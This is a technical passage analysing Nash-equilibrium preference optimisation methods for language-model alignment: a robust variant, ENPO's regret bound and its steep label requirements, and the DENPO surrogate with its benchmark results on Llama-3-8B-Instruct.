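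### Guarding against errors in the preference model

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh et al., 2026) accounts for possible error in the fitted win probabilities by considering all preference functions whose KL divergence from the fitted one, summed over pairs of responses, is at most ρ. The learner seeks the policy that scores best when an adversary chooses both a preference function from this set and the opposing policy.

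The guarantee covers estimation error if and only if the true win probabilities lie in the set. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs. If each pair is close to even and has 100 labels, a set with a radius of about 0.2 contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence. This requires 2,800 labels for one prompt, whereas the dialogue dataset in the DP3O experiments has one label per prompt. Ahmed and colleagues generally expect users or experts to choose ρ, so the guarantee then depends on how well they choose it.

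The exact robust problem is computationally hard, even for a fixed policy. Ahmed and colleagues replace it with a proxy that uses a multiplier to penalize the adversary for moving away from the fitted preferences, and they solve the proxy with an optimistic form of mirror descent. The averaged policy falls short of the best worst-case score by order 1/√T plus an approximation error, which is at least ρ/(4β) under their conditions. In their small test games, β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, so this error would be at least 1, the full range of a win probability. A further assumption removes this error. The bound on the number of steps also contains a factor of e^(1/β) in the worst case, so the exponential dependence that other algorithms have in the number of labels appears here in the amount of computation.

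The theory applies to a finite list of responses, and Ahmed and colleagues state that their experiments verify none of the guarantees. In games with three responses and one nearly even comparison, the robust policy removed 96% of the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case shortfall at ρ = 0.2. A policy trained with too large a ρ (0.4) did worse than the ordinary one when the actual error was 0.1 or less.

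The summarisation experiments started from PairRM, a small published preference model that looks at both responses together and can therefore represent cyclic preferences. On real model outputs, 1.4% of its triples were cyclic. Three language models not used in training then compared the robust policy with Nash-MD. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six configurations and tied in the sixth. This result shows that the policy performs well under preferences other than PairRM's, but it does not show how people would judge the policy, because the judges were also trained models.

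## ENPO, a regret bound without a minimax oracle

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) is an iterative method for the preference game with regret of order √T and no factor of e^(1/β). In a June 2026 preprint, Nan and colleagues extended INPO's mirror descent update with a likelihood term that keeps each policy close to the previous one and an explorer that proposes responses the policy would rarely produce. ENPO does not solve a game or fit a preference model. Its proof instead assumes that two optimisations over policies are solved exactly in each round, and the total number of labels grows with the fourth power of the number of rounds.

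### A round of ENPO

The main policy and the explorer both start as the reference policy. Round t has four steps.

1. Collect. Draw t pairs, each with one response from the earlier policy π_(t−2) and one from the explorer e_(t−1), and add them to the pairs from previous rounds. Also draw t single responses ỹ_1, …, ỹ_t from the current policy π_(t−1).
2. Label. For every response y in any pair so far, draw t new opponents from π_(t−1) and ask the labeller to compare y with each of them. The share of wins, P̂_t(y), estimates the win rate of y against π_(t−1).
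3. Train. Choose π_t as the policy π that minimises

Σ_s avg_s [ h(y, y′) − η(P̂_t(y) − P̂_t(y′)) ]² − α_t Σ_i log π(ỹ_i).

4. Explore. Choose the next explorer e_t by maximising a ratio defined below.

In the third step, avg_s is the average over the pairs collected in round s, and h is the function from INPO's loss with π_(t−1) as the current policy. At the exact mirror descent update, h equals η times the difference in win rates, so only label noise remains in the squared terms.

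INPO can compare the two responses in a pair directly because both come from the current policy. ENPO's pairs come from an older policy and the explorer, so a direct comparison would measure win rates against the wrong opponents. The labeller has to compare each response with fresh samples from π_(t−1) instead. Because π_(t−1) changes every round, the old estimates go out of date, and ENPO needs new labels for every response it has collected. Reweighting the old labels to match the new policy would avoid the relabelling, but the weights could be as large as the probability ratio between two policies, which may be exponential in 1/β.

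### A likelihood term that holds the policy back

The last term in the training loss, which requires no labels, rewards a policy for giving high probability to the learner's own recent responses. Averaged over many samples from π_(t−1), log π(ỹ) is highest when π = π_(t−1), and any other policy falls short of that maximum by KL(π_(t−1) ‖ π). The term therefore pulls π_t towards the previous policy, adding to the pull already in mirror descent.

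XPO's extra term has the opposite sign to ENPO's. It lowers the likelihood of responses from the reference policy, which pushes the learner towards untested answers, whereas ENPO's term raises the likelihood of responses from the current policy, which keeps the learner close to that policy. Nan and colleagues call their term pessimistic and leave all deliberate exploration to the second policy. They cite earlier work showing that simple optimism can waste samples on strategically irrelevant parts of a game. They also compare their term with magnetic mirror descent, an earlier method that adds regularisation to stabilise learning in games.

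In the a, b, c game, the two signs lead to opposite choices. In the INPO counterexample at β = 0.02, the squared terms cannot distinguish between policies as long as all the samples are b. ENPO's likelihood term then selects the reference policy, which gives b a higher probability than any other policy in the class. A term with XPO's sign would select the policy that gives b the lowest probability.

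So ENPO's main policy by itself would get stuck in this game just as INPO does. Only the explorer can get it moving.

### The explorer's ratio

Having chosen π_t, the learner searches over pairs of policies in its class Π, a candidate explorer e and an alternative π that it might have chosen in place of π_t. For each response, let

D(y) = log π_t(y) − log π(y),

which measures how far the two policies disagree about y. The explorer e_t is the e in the pair that maximises

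( average of D(ỹ_i) − E_(y∼e)[D(y)] )² / ( λ + Σ_s avg_s [D(y) − D(y′)]² ).

The numerator measures how differently π_t and π rate the explorer's responses relative to the learner's. The denominator is their total disagreement on the pairs already collected, plus a positive constant λ. A large ratio means the two policies agree about the past pairs but disagree about the explorer's responses, so the data so far give little reason to prefer π_t to π.

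The relevant alternative is the exact mirror descent update, the learner's target. The learner does not know this policy, but the search covers every alternative in the class, so the maximum ratio is at least as large as the ratio for the exact update.

The explorer in Optimistic ELHF works on the same principle but uses disagreement between two preference models. ENPO measures it between two policies, whose log-probabilities the learner can compute without a labeller. The ratio does not measure response quality, so an explorer trained this way may waste samples on nonsensical responses to which the policies assign different probabilities.

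### The a, b, c game with only b in the data

Suppose again that all the data are b and that π_t is the reference policy. The denominator is then λ for every choice of e and π, because D(b) − D(b) = 0. Only the numerator matters, and it simplifies to

( e(a) [D(b) − D(a)] + e(c) [D(b) − D(c)] )².

The alternative here is the Nash policy, which at β = 0.02 answers a 79% of the time, b 3% and c 18%. D(b) − D(a) is then about 15.8, and D(b) − D(c) is about 14.3. The table gives the numerator for three candidate explorers.

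| Candidate explorer | Chance of a or c | Numerator |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 7.5 in a million | 0.00000001 |
| Nash policy | 97% | 227 |
| Mirror descent update that answers a 99.9% of the time | over 99.9% | 249 |

These numbers change with other alternatives, but the reference policy scores close to zero against all of them because it almost always answers b. ENPO therefore picks an explorer that nearly always answers a or c, and the second round almost certainly compares a or c with the learner's responses.

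However, the example assumes an exact search. A program that estimated the numerator from samples, starting with the explorer at the reference policy, would draw only b and get a value of exactly zero. To find a better explorer, it would have to draw about 134,000 responses or already have a policy that favours a or c. ENPO uses fewer labels to find rare responses, but it moves the work of searching for them to the explorer step.

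### The regret bound

Nan and colleagues make four assumptions.

- The policy class Π is finite and contains the reference policy and the Nash policy.
- For every policy in Π that is not already very close to the Nash policy, Π also contains its exact mirror descent update. "Very close" means a KL divergence of at most c/T for some constant c.
- The log-probabilities that any two policies in Π give to a response differ by at most V/β, with V at least 1.
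- The two win probabilities of each pair add up to one.

The second assumption needs its exception because exact updates generally keep approaching the Nash policy without reaching it, so no finite class could contain them all. The assumption is somewhat milder than the one behind Huang and colleagues' iterative χPO because it requires the class to contain the updates only under the true preferences, not under every candidate preference function.

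The step size is η = 2β/(1 + 4β²), or roughly 2β when β is small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(T/2) gap(π_best) ≤ max{ (1 + 2e^(η(2V+1)))/η · [ V/β + 20 √(SλT) ], (1 + 4V) √(cT/2) }.

Here λ = 16(1 + (V² + 1)/β²)L², where L is a logarithm that grows with T, |Π| and 1/δ. Like the eluder coefficient, the exploration coefficient S ≥ 1 bounds the sum over T rounds of ratios like the explorer's. If V, S and c do not depend on T, the right side is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

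π_best is the candidate with the smallest duality gap among the T policies and their uniform mixture. Picking it out requires knowing each candidate's gap, and the algorithm does not estimate these. The difficulty comes from the exception in the second assumption. If some policy along the way lands very close to the Nash policy, the theorem guarantees that policy but says nothing about later ones. When the updates stay in the class throughout, a companion theorem bounds Reg_T itself, and the mixture is then a safe choice.

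### Where the √T comes from

The proof compares each policy π_t with π_t*, the exact mirror descent update of π_(t−1). For any fixed opponent π, the standard inequality for mirror descent gives

η [J(π, π_(t−1)) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_(t−1)) − KL(π ‖ π_t*) + KL(π_(t−1) ‖ π_t*).

If every update were exact, the first two terms on the right would cancel from one round to the next and leave at most V/β in total. The last term measures how far the policy moves. Analyses of mirror descent usually keep this movement small by shrinking the step size as T grows. ENPO can use a constant step size because the KL penalty makes each exact update contract towards the Nash policy, so the policy moves less as it gets closer. Total regret under exact updates would then be at most a constant independent of T. The √T in the theorem therefore comes entirely from errors in the updates.

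Let E be the sum of these errors, KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t*), over all rounds. Each round's error splits into two parts.

The likelihood term controls the local part, which is the average of log(π_t*/π_t) over responses from π_(t−1). Since π_t minimises the training loss and π_t* is in the class, π_t can give the learner's samples a lower likelihood than π_t* does only if it fits the pairs better. But π_t* fits them perfectly apart from label noise, so the local part is at most a noise term minus a multiple of the squared errors of π_t on past pairs.

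The other part measures how much worse the errors of π_t are on the opponent's responses than on the learner's. No amount of data on the learner's own responses limits this part. It is at most a multiple of the explorer's ratio, plus the same multiple of squared errors on past pairs that the local part subtracts. The squared-error terms cancel, so only the ratios remain to be summed.

These ratios cannot stay large. The next round's pairs come from π_(t−1) and e_t, the two sources that the numerator compares, so a disagreement that makes the numerator large also increases the denominator in later rounds. This is also why step 1 draws from π_(t−2) rather than the current policy. Over T rounds, the ratios sum to at most a constant times S, and balancing this sum against λ gives an E of at most 20√(SλT).

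The factor e^(η(2V+1)) enters when the proof bounds the movement. The contraction argument limits KL(π_t* ‖ π_(t−1)), but the inequality contains the same divergence with its arguments reversed, and converting one into the other introduces this factor.

### Labels grow with the fourth power of the rounds

By round t, ENPO has collected 1 + 2 + … + t pairs, or t(t + 1) responses. Each response needs t new labels, so the round uses t²(t + 1) labels if all the responses are different. The last column below is 1/√T, the gap we would get if all constants and logarithms in the theorem were one.

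| Rounds | Labels in the last round | Total labels | 1/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 3,410 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.01 million | 25.8 million | 0.10 |
| 400 | 64 million | 6.4 billion | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 2.5 quadrillion | 0.01 |

The total number of labels over T rounds is about T⁴/4. ENPO needs on the order of ε^(−2) rounds to reach a gap of ε, and therefore on the order of ε^(−8) labels, so halving the gap multiplies the labels by 256. Optimistic ELHF reaches a gap of ε with on the order of ε^(−2) labels. Both algorithms have √T regret, but ENPO's average regret falls only like N^(−1/8) in the number of labels N.

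Most of the labels go to old responses. In round 100, only 200 of the 10,100 responses are new, and relabelling the rest takes 98% of the round's labels. An explicit preference model could predict those win rates without asking anyone, but ENPO was designed to avoid fitting one.

Nan and colleagues say that they did not optimise the batch sizes and that better sampling might reduce them. They note that the general version of XPO also needs t samples in round t unless it can reuse all its samples. Reuse requires a fixed sampling policy, but in a game the relevant opponents keep changing. Nan and colleagues also prove that if two responses are each compared once with the same opponent, the square loss on those labels has the same minimiser on average as the loss with exact win rates, so repeated labels only reduce noise. If one label per response were enough, the requirement would fall to about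 ε^(−6).

In the a, b, c game, ENPO's schedule requires a very large number of labels even at moderate β. At β = 0.02 the theorem's step size is about 0.04, and even exact mirror descent then takes about 870 rounds to make a as likely as b. By that round, ENPO would have used about 142 billion labels. INPO uses about 67,000 labels before it first samples a or c. It needs more labels after that, but with η = 1 it would then take only about 35 exact updates to make a as likely as b. If we compare only the labels INPO uses before it first samples a or c with those ENPO uses to make a as likely as b, the two counts are equal at β of about 0.007, at about 6 × 10^14 labels each, and ENPO's is smaller below that. At β = 0.0025, ENPO's count is about 2 × 10^18 and INPO's is about 7 × 10^42.

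### Constants, coverage and the two searches

Nan and colleagues simplify the factor 1 + 2e^(η(2V+1)) to 3e^(3V), which makes the bound look looser than it is. Exact mirror descent updates stay within 1/β of the reference policy in log-probability, so V = 2 covers any two of them. With V = 2, the simplified factor is about 1,210, while the original is 6.2 at β = 0.1 and approaches 3 as β falls.

A class of real language models may need a much larger V. If Π contained two policies with a KL divergence of 456, as between Ye and colleagues' two Gemma models, V would have to be at least 45.6 at β = 0.1, and the original factor would be about 100 million. The claim of "no exponential dependence on 1/β" therefore holds under the assumption that V stays fixed for the class as β changes.

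The remaining dependence on β is polynomial but steep. Both 1/η and √λ grow like 1/β, so the bound on the gap grows like 1/(β²√T). To keep this bound fixed, the number of rounds must grow like β^(−4) and the number of labels like β^(−16), so halving β multiplies the number of labels by 65,536.

The constants are also large. With β = 0.1, δ = 5%, a million candidate policies and the most favourable values V = 1 and S = 1, a learner that never leaves the reference policy has an average regret of at most 1/2. The theorem guarantees a lower regret than that only after about 3 × 10^13 rounds, or 10^53 labels.

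The theorem's settings would also make learning very slow in a shorter run. In the a, b, c game at β = 0.02 with T = 1,000, the likelihood term gives the average log-probability of the learner's samples a weight of about 680,000, against a weight of 1 for each past round's squared error. If a has reached a probability of 10%, then even in the last round, moving to the exact update would add about 30 times as much to the loss through the likelihood term as it could remove through the squared terms, so the learner would not move. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the bound is far above 1/2 at that point. Anyone running the method would need a much smaller weight, which the proof does not cover.

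The exploration coefficient S is the least understood part of the bound. Nan and colleagues show that S is at most a constant times log(eT) times a coverage number for pairs of responses. For a single prompt, this coverage number is the square of XPO's coverability coefficient C_cov. It is at most 9 in the a, b, c game, which has three responses, but for language models it is as uncertain as C_cov.

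ENPO's training step is close to ordinary fine-tuning, with a square loss and a likelihood term that gradient descent handles routinely. The explorer step is much harder. It maximises a ratio over two policies at once, and an expectation is taken over samples from one of them, the explorer, so each change to the explorer requires new samples. Both policies are chosen to increase the ratio, which makes this a joint maximisation rather than a max-min problem, so ENPO needs no minimax oracle, as claimed. However, the search is still over pairs of language models, and the objective is not concave in their weights.

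The proof allows for some error in the search. If the explorer always reached at least a tenth of the highest possible ratio, the sum of the maximum ratios would grow by at most a factor of 10, and the √T rate would still hold. Error in a minimax oracle is more harmful because it adds to the regret in every round. But in the a, b, c example, an explorer stuck at the reference policy reaches only about one part in 20 billion of the highest ratio, and a search based on samples would not detect the shortfall.

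### Claims of priority and later work

Nan and colleagues describe the theorem as the first sample-efficiency result of its type. They say the only earlier sample-complexity result built directly on mirror descent steps is Huang and colleagues' offline bound for iterative χPO. They also claim to resolve an open problem posed by Lee and colleagues, which they describe as a request for efficient algorithms based on mirror-descent oracles.

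Both claims come from the ENPO paper itself. On the second, the two papers measure regret differently. Lee and colleagues use the stricter measure, the sum of the gaps over all rounds, arguing that the main policy is the one developers would deploy. ENPO's theorems do not bound that sum. If the open problem asks for low regret in that stricter sense, the theorem as stated answers a weaker version of it. "Efficient" also has to mean a polynomial number of labels, since the explorer step has no known computationally efficient implementation.

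A later paper approaches the same regret question from the opposite direction. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, drop the explorer and try to remove the complexity coefficient instead. When the learner observes a numerical reward for each response, they prove that greedy sampling from a fitted reward model has regret of order

(1/β) e^(2/β) log T log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound contains no eluder coefficient, and they extend the approach to pairwise labels, both with and without an underlying reward. The price is the exponential factor, about 485 million at β = 0.1. It comes from the same bound on probability ratios as in the earlier greedy analysis.

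Wang and colleagues also analyse versions with an explicit exploration bonus, whose bounds do contain the eluder coefficient. They find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, but exploration overtakes it as the penalty weakens. This is consistent with the case for ENPO's explorer at small β, although their algorithms start from a class of candidate reward or preference functions and ENPO does not.

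## DENPO, the version run on a language model

Nan and colleagues ran Direct ENPO (DENPO) on a language model instead of ENPO itself. DENPO keeps the likelihood term but replaces the explorer's search over pairs of policies with a short DPO training run. It beat INPO and XPO on chat benchmarks, and it kept working at step sizes where INPO made the model worse. The regret theorem does not cover DENPO, because the replacement explorer only exaggerates the learner's last update.

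### From ENPO's ratio to a DPO loss

The learner's training step changes little. In round t, ENPO compares every response with t opponents, while DENPO uses one in its published form and four in the experiments. Using fewer opponents only makes the estimated win rates noisier. The experiments also train only on the current round's pairs, whereas ENPO's loss includes the pairs from every round so far. This avoids relabelling old responses but is a heuristic, because the proof uses the old pairs to limit later errors.

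The explorer changes much more. As before, let D(y) = log π_t(y) − log π(y) be the disagreement between the new policy and an alternative π. ENPO's explorer e maximises A²/B, where A is the average of D on the explorer's responses minus its average on the learner's samples, and B is a constant plus the squared disagreement on past pairs. Nan and colleagues turn this ratio into a trainable loss in seven steps.

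1. They rewrite the ratio as the maximum over ω of 2ωA − ω²B. The maximum lies at ω = A/B, where the expression equals A²/B, so this step is an identity.
2. They replace ω and B with a single constant c, which leaves E_{y∼e}[D(y)] − c E_{y∼π_(t−1)}[D(y)]. This is a heuristic. B was the only part of the objective that recorded which comparisons the learner had already made.
3. They write the second term as −c KL(π_(t−1) ‖ π). The two expressions differ by an amount that depends on neither π nor e, so this is again an identity for the purpose of maximising.
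4. They set the alternative π equal to the previous policy, π_(t−1). Any fixed choice of π gives a lower bound on the maximum over π. The KL term becomes zero and c drops out.
5. They subtract b KL(e ‖ π_(t−1)), with b > 0, to keep the explorer near the previous policy. This is a heuristic. Without it, the best explorer would always give the response whose probability had risen by the largest factor.
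6. They solve the resulting problem as in the DPO derivation. The solution is exact:

   e_t(y) ∝ π_(t−1)(y) · (π_t(y) / π_(t−1)(y))^(1/b).

7. They train the explorer on pairs the learner already has. In each pair, the preferred response is the one with the larger value of log π_t − log π_(t−1), and the loss is the DPO loss with π_(t−1) as the reference and b in place of β. This needs no labeller.

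The last step is a heuristic too. DPO recovers the formula in step 6 only if the labels are random draws with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Here the same response always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the explorer makes that response more probable relative to the other. How far the explorer moves therefore depends on how long it is trained. Nan and colleagues report neither b nor the weight of the likelihood term.

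The bound in step 4 can be extremely loose. If the explorer gives some response more than c times its previous probability, an alternative policy can increase the objective without limit by making that response less and less likely. The exact search would therefore find alternatives that give the explorer's responses very different probabilities than π_t does. DENPO considers only one alternative, the previous round's policy.

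### What the surrogate explorer samples

With b = 1, the explorer is the new policy. A larger b puts it between the old and new policies, and a smaller b puts it beyond the new one. If π_t is the exact mirror descent update with step size η, the explorer is the update with step size η/b.

In the earlier worked step of the a, b, c game, the reference policy gave the three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the update with η = 1 moved them to 0.265, 0.589 and 0.146. With b = 1/2, the explorer would take a step twice as large, giving 0.339, 0.559 and 0.102.

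ENPO's explorer looks for responses, good or bad, for which the data do not determine the next policy, while DENPO's favours responses that the last update made more likely. This probably makes DENPO's samples more sensible, but it removes the part of the method meant to find what the learner had missed.

Nan and colleagues do not test DENPO on their counterexample to INPO, but the result follows from their formulas. In that game at β = 0.02, the likelihood term keeps the learner at the reference policy while all the data are b, as it does in ENPO. Because the policy has not moved, π_t / π_(t−1) is 1 for every response, and the explorer equals the reference policy whatever the value of b. The next round therefore draws from the same distribution as the last.

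DENPO therefore takes as long as INPO to sample its first a or c. DENPO's likelihood term makes the reference policy the only minimiser in the class, whereas INPO stays at that policy only because the counterexample breaks a tie in the policy's favour.

The regret proof fails at the same point because it requires an explorer that reaches at least a fixed share of the highest ratio, and an explorer that stays at the reference policy falls far short of that share. ENPO's theorem therefore does not rule out the exponential dependence on 1/β for DENPO.

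Even after the learner has found a, extrapolation works slowly from such a low starting point. If an update triples the odds of a against b, an explorer with b = 1/2 multiplies them by nine. That raises the probability of a from 3.7 to about 34 in a million, so the explorer would still produce it about once in 30,000 samples.

A real language model is less rigid than this game because training on one response changes the probabilities of many others, including some that nobody has sampled. The explorer can amplify those changes. If the model generalises in a useful direction, the explorer will propose responses further in that direction.

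But the sampling settings in the experiments tend to exclude rare responses. All generation used top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each position keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If a, b and c were single tokens, this rule would always discard a and c, so neither the learner nor the explorer would produce them. A rare response of several tokens can still appear if each token is likely enough to be kept.

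### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, using 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per iteration, and repeated every configuration three times. For each prompt, DENPO compared one response from the learner and one from the explorer with four responses from the current policy. INPO ran a tournament among eight responses. XPO drew eight responses from the current policy and eight from the reference policy.

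The next table shows results after the last iteration, averaged over the three runs. INPO uses its default step size, which worked best for it, and DENPO uses the largest of the four step sizes tried. Two judges scored AlpacaEval 2, and one of them, GPT-4o mini, also scored the other two benchmarks.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
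|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.83 | 28.61 | 6.64 | 36.40 |
| XPO | 47.06 | 40.75 | 6.91 | 45.33 |
| INPO, default | 53.69 | 45.81 | 6.99 | 50.83 |
| DENPO, largest step | 58.33 | 47.93 | 7.04 | 55.10 |

DENPO's lead over INPO is clearest on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o mini as judge, at 4.6 points with a standard error of about 0.6. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the lead shrinks to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 0.9. On Arena-Hard it is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and on MT-Bench the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. These standard errors are only rough estimates because they come from three runs per method.

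Comparing the two methods at the same step size gives a different picture. A smaller 1/η means a larger step.

| 1/η | β | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | INPO, Arena-Hard (%) | DENPO, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 (default) | 0.0025 | 53.69 | 52.03 | 50.83 | 50.70 |
| 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 52.09 | 52.56 | 48.57 | 53.07 |
| 0.001875 | 0.00125 | 46.25 | 57.57 | 38.70 | 51.43 |
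| 0.0009375 | 0.000625 | 30.24 | 58.33 | 17.67 | 55.10 |

(The AlpacaEval 2 columns use GPT-4o mini.) At the default setting, DENPO scores slightly lower than INPO on all four measures. At the largest step size, DENPO gets its best results, while INPO ends below the starting model. The 28-point difference on AlpacaEval 2 is far too large to be chance, so the experiments give good evidence that DENPO is stable at step sizes that badly degrade INPO.

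Across the four settings, DENPO's AlpacaEval 2 score stays between 52 and 58, while INPO's ranges from 30 to 54. This stability is useful in practice because developers often do not know the right step size in advance.

The evidence that DENPO is better than a well-tuned INPO is weaker. The headline comparison uses the best of DENPO's four settings, which Nan and colleagues chose on the same benchmarks they report. INPO's default is also the best of its four, so the selection favours both methods, but the scores of DENPO's settings are close enough that noise could have influenced the choice. Averaged over all four settings, DENPO leads default INPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o mini, 0.5 with GPT-4 Turbo and 1.7 on Arena-Hard.

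INPO did best at the smallest step tried and DENPO at the largest, so INPO might improve with a smaller step and DENPO with a larger one. XPO had only one configuration.

The sweep changes more than the step size. The weight on the reference policy, ηβ, is 1/3 at the default setting, as in the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but 2/3 in the other three. The last two settings also have a smaller β. INPO's decline down the table could therefore come partly from the change in weights or in β. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods within each row.

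None of these settings is close to those in ENPO's theorem. At β = 0.000625, the theorem's step size is about 0.00125, while the best DENPO run used 1,067, about 850,000 times as large.

### What DENPO costs

Each DENPO round requires roughly as much sampling and labelling as a round of standard iterative training, but not the same amount of computation, although Nan and colleagues write that the two require about the same resources overall.

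| Per iteration | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Tokens (millions) | 100 | 54 | 68 |
| Optimiser steps | 217 | 109 | 311 |
| GPU-hours | 12.54 | 7.17 | 15.92 |

DENPO uses 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as INPO, mainly because it trains two models in each iteration. It also trains on every pair, while INPO discards the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins. A developer could run INPO twice, with different step sizes, using the compute of one three-iteration DENPO run.

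DENPO compares well with INPO when labels are the main expense. After two iterations, DENPO had used 320,000 comparisons and scored 56.22% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o mini and 53.03% on Arena-Hard. INPO used 600,000 comparisons over three iterations and scored lower on both.

To match computation, Nan and colleagues extended one INPO run to six iterations, which took 45.9 GPU-hours, against 47.9 for three iterations of DENPO. By then, INPO had fallen to 45.56% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.8% on Arena-Hard, while DENPO scored 57.88% and 54.0%. INPO's best checkpoint is the fairer comparison, since a developer would stop before the decline. That checkpoint scored 54.04% on AlpacaEval 2 and 51.8% on Arena-Hard. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it scored 45.22% and DENPO scored 46.46%. The two methods tied on MT-Bench.

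DENPO also beat XPO in this comparison, reaching 57.40% after 31.3 GPU-hours, while XPO reached 45.65% after 37.7. Both matched-budget comparisons rest on a single run. DENPO's leads over INPO's best checkpoint, 1.2 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

With a small budget, the ranking reverses. After one iteration, DENPO scores lower than default INPO with both AlpacaEval 2 judges, despite using more than twice the computation.

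### Which part of the method helps

Nan and colleagues credit both the likelihood term and the explorer, but they report no run that uses one without the other. The pattern across step sizes suggests that the likelihood term matters a lot. INPO's square loss constrains only the difference between two responses, so training can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to text that nobody has judged. At the largest step size, INPO's target for that difference is 533, and reaching it could mean multiplying the odds between two responses by about 10^231. The likelihood term limits this damage by directly rewarding the learner for making its own responses more likely.

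The timing of the gains is some evidence that the explorer helps. In the published algorithm, the first explorer is the reference policy, so only the second and third iterations sample from a trained explorer. DENPO trails INPO under both AlpacaEval 2 judges after the first iteration and leads on all four measures after the second. However, the two methods use different step sizes in that comparison, and INPO may have reached its limit sooner.

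At the default step size, DENPO gains nothing over INPO. The explorer may find little that INPO misses. But there could also have been little exploration to benefit from, because a smaller step by the learner keeps the surrogate explorer closer to the old policy.

Two other differences could explain the stability. INPO gives every pair a target of η/2, while DENPO's target depends on how the two responses did against the four opponents. If the labels follow the reward model's ranking and all six responses come from similar policies, a third of DENPO's pairs have a target of zero, and the average size of the target is η/3. The methods also choose their training pairs differently. An INPO run with DENPO's pairs and targets would show how much of the stability comes from these two differences alone.

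The experiments take their labels from a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so no cycles can arise and the case for general preferences goes untested. The highest-scoring response is unbeaten, and with a negligible KL penalty the game has the same solution as maximising the score. The benchmarks compare each policy with fixed answers or grade it directly, so they measure neither the duality gap nor how well the best opponent could do against the policy.

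The scale is also limited. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dates from April 2024, two years before the preprint, and INPO's gains on it suggest that passive sampling already works on this model. Nan and colleagues report no DENPO run longer than three iterations, so it is unknown whether DENPO avoids the decline INPO showed by its sixth iteration.
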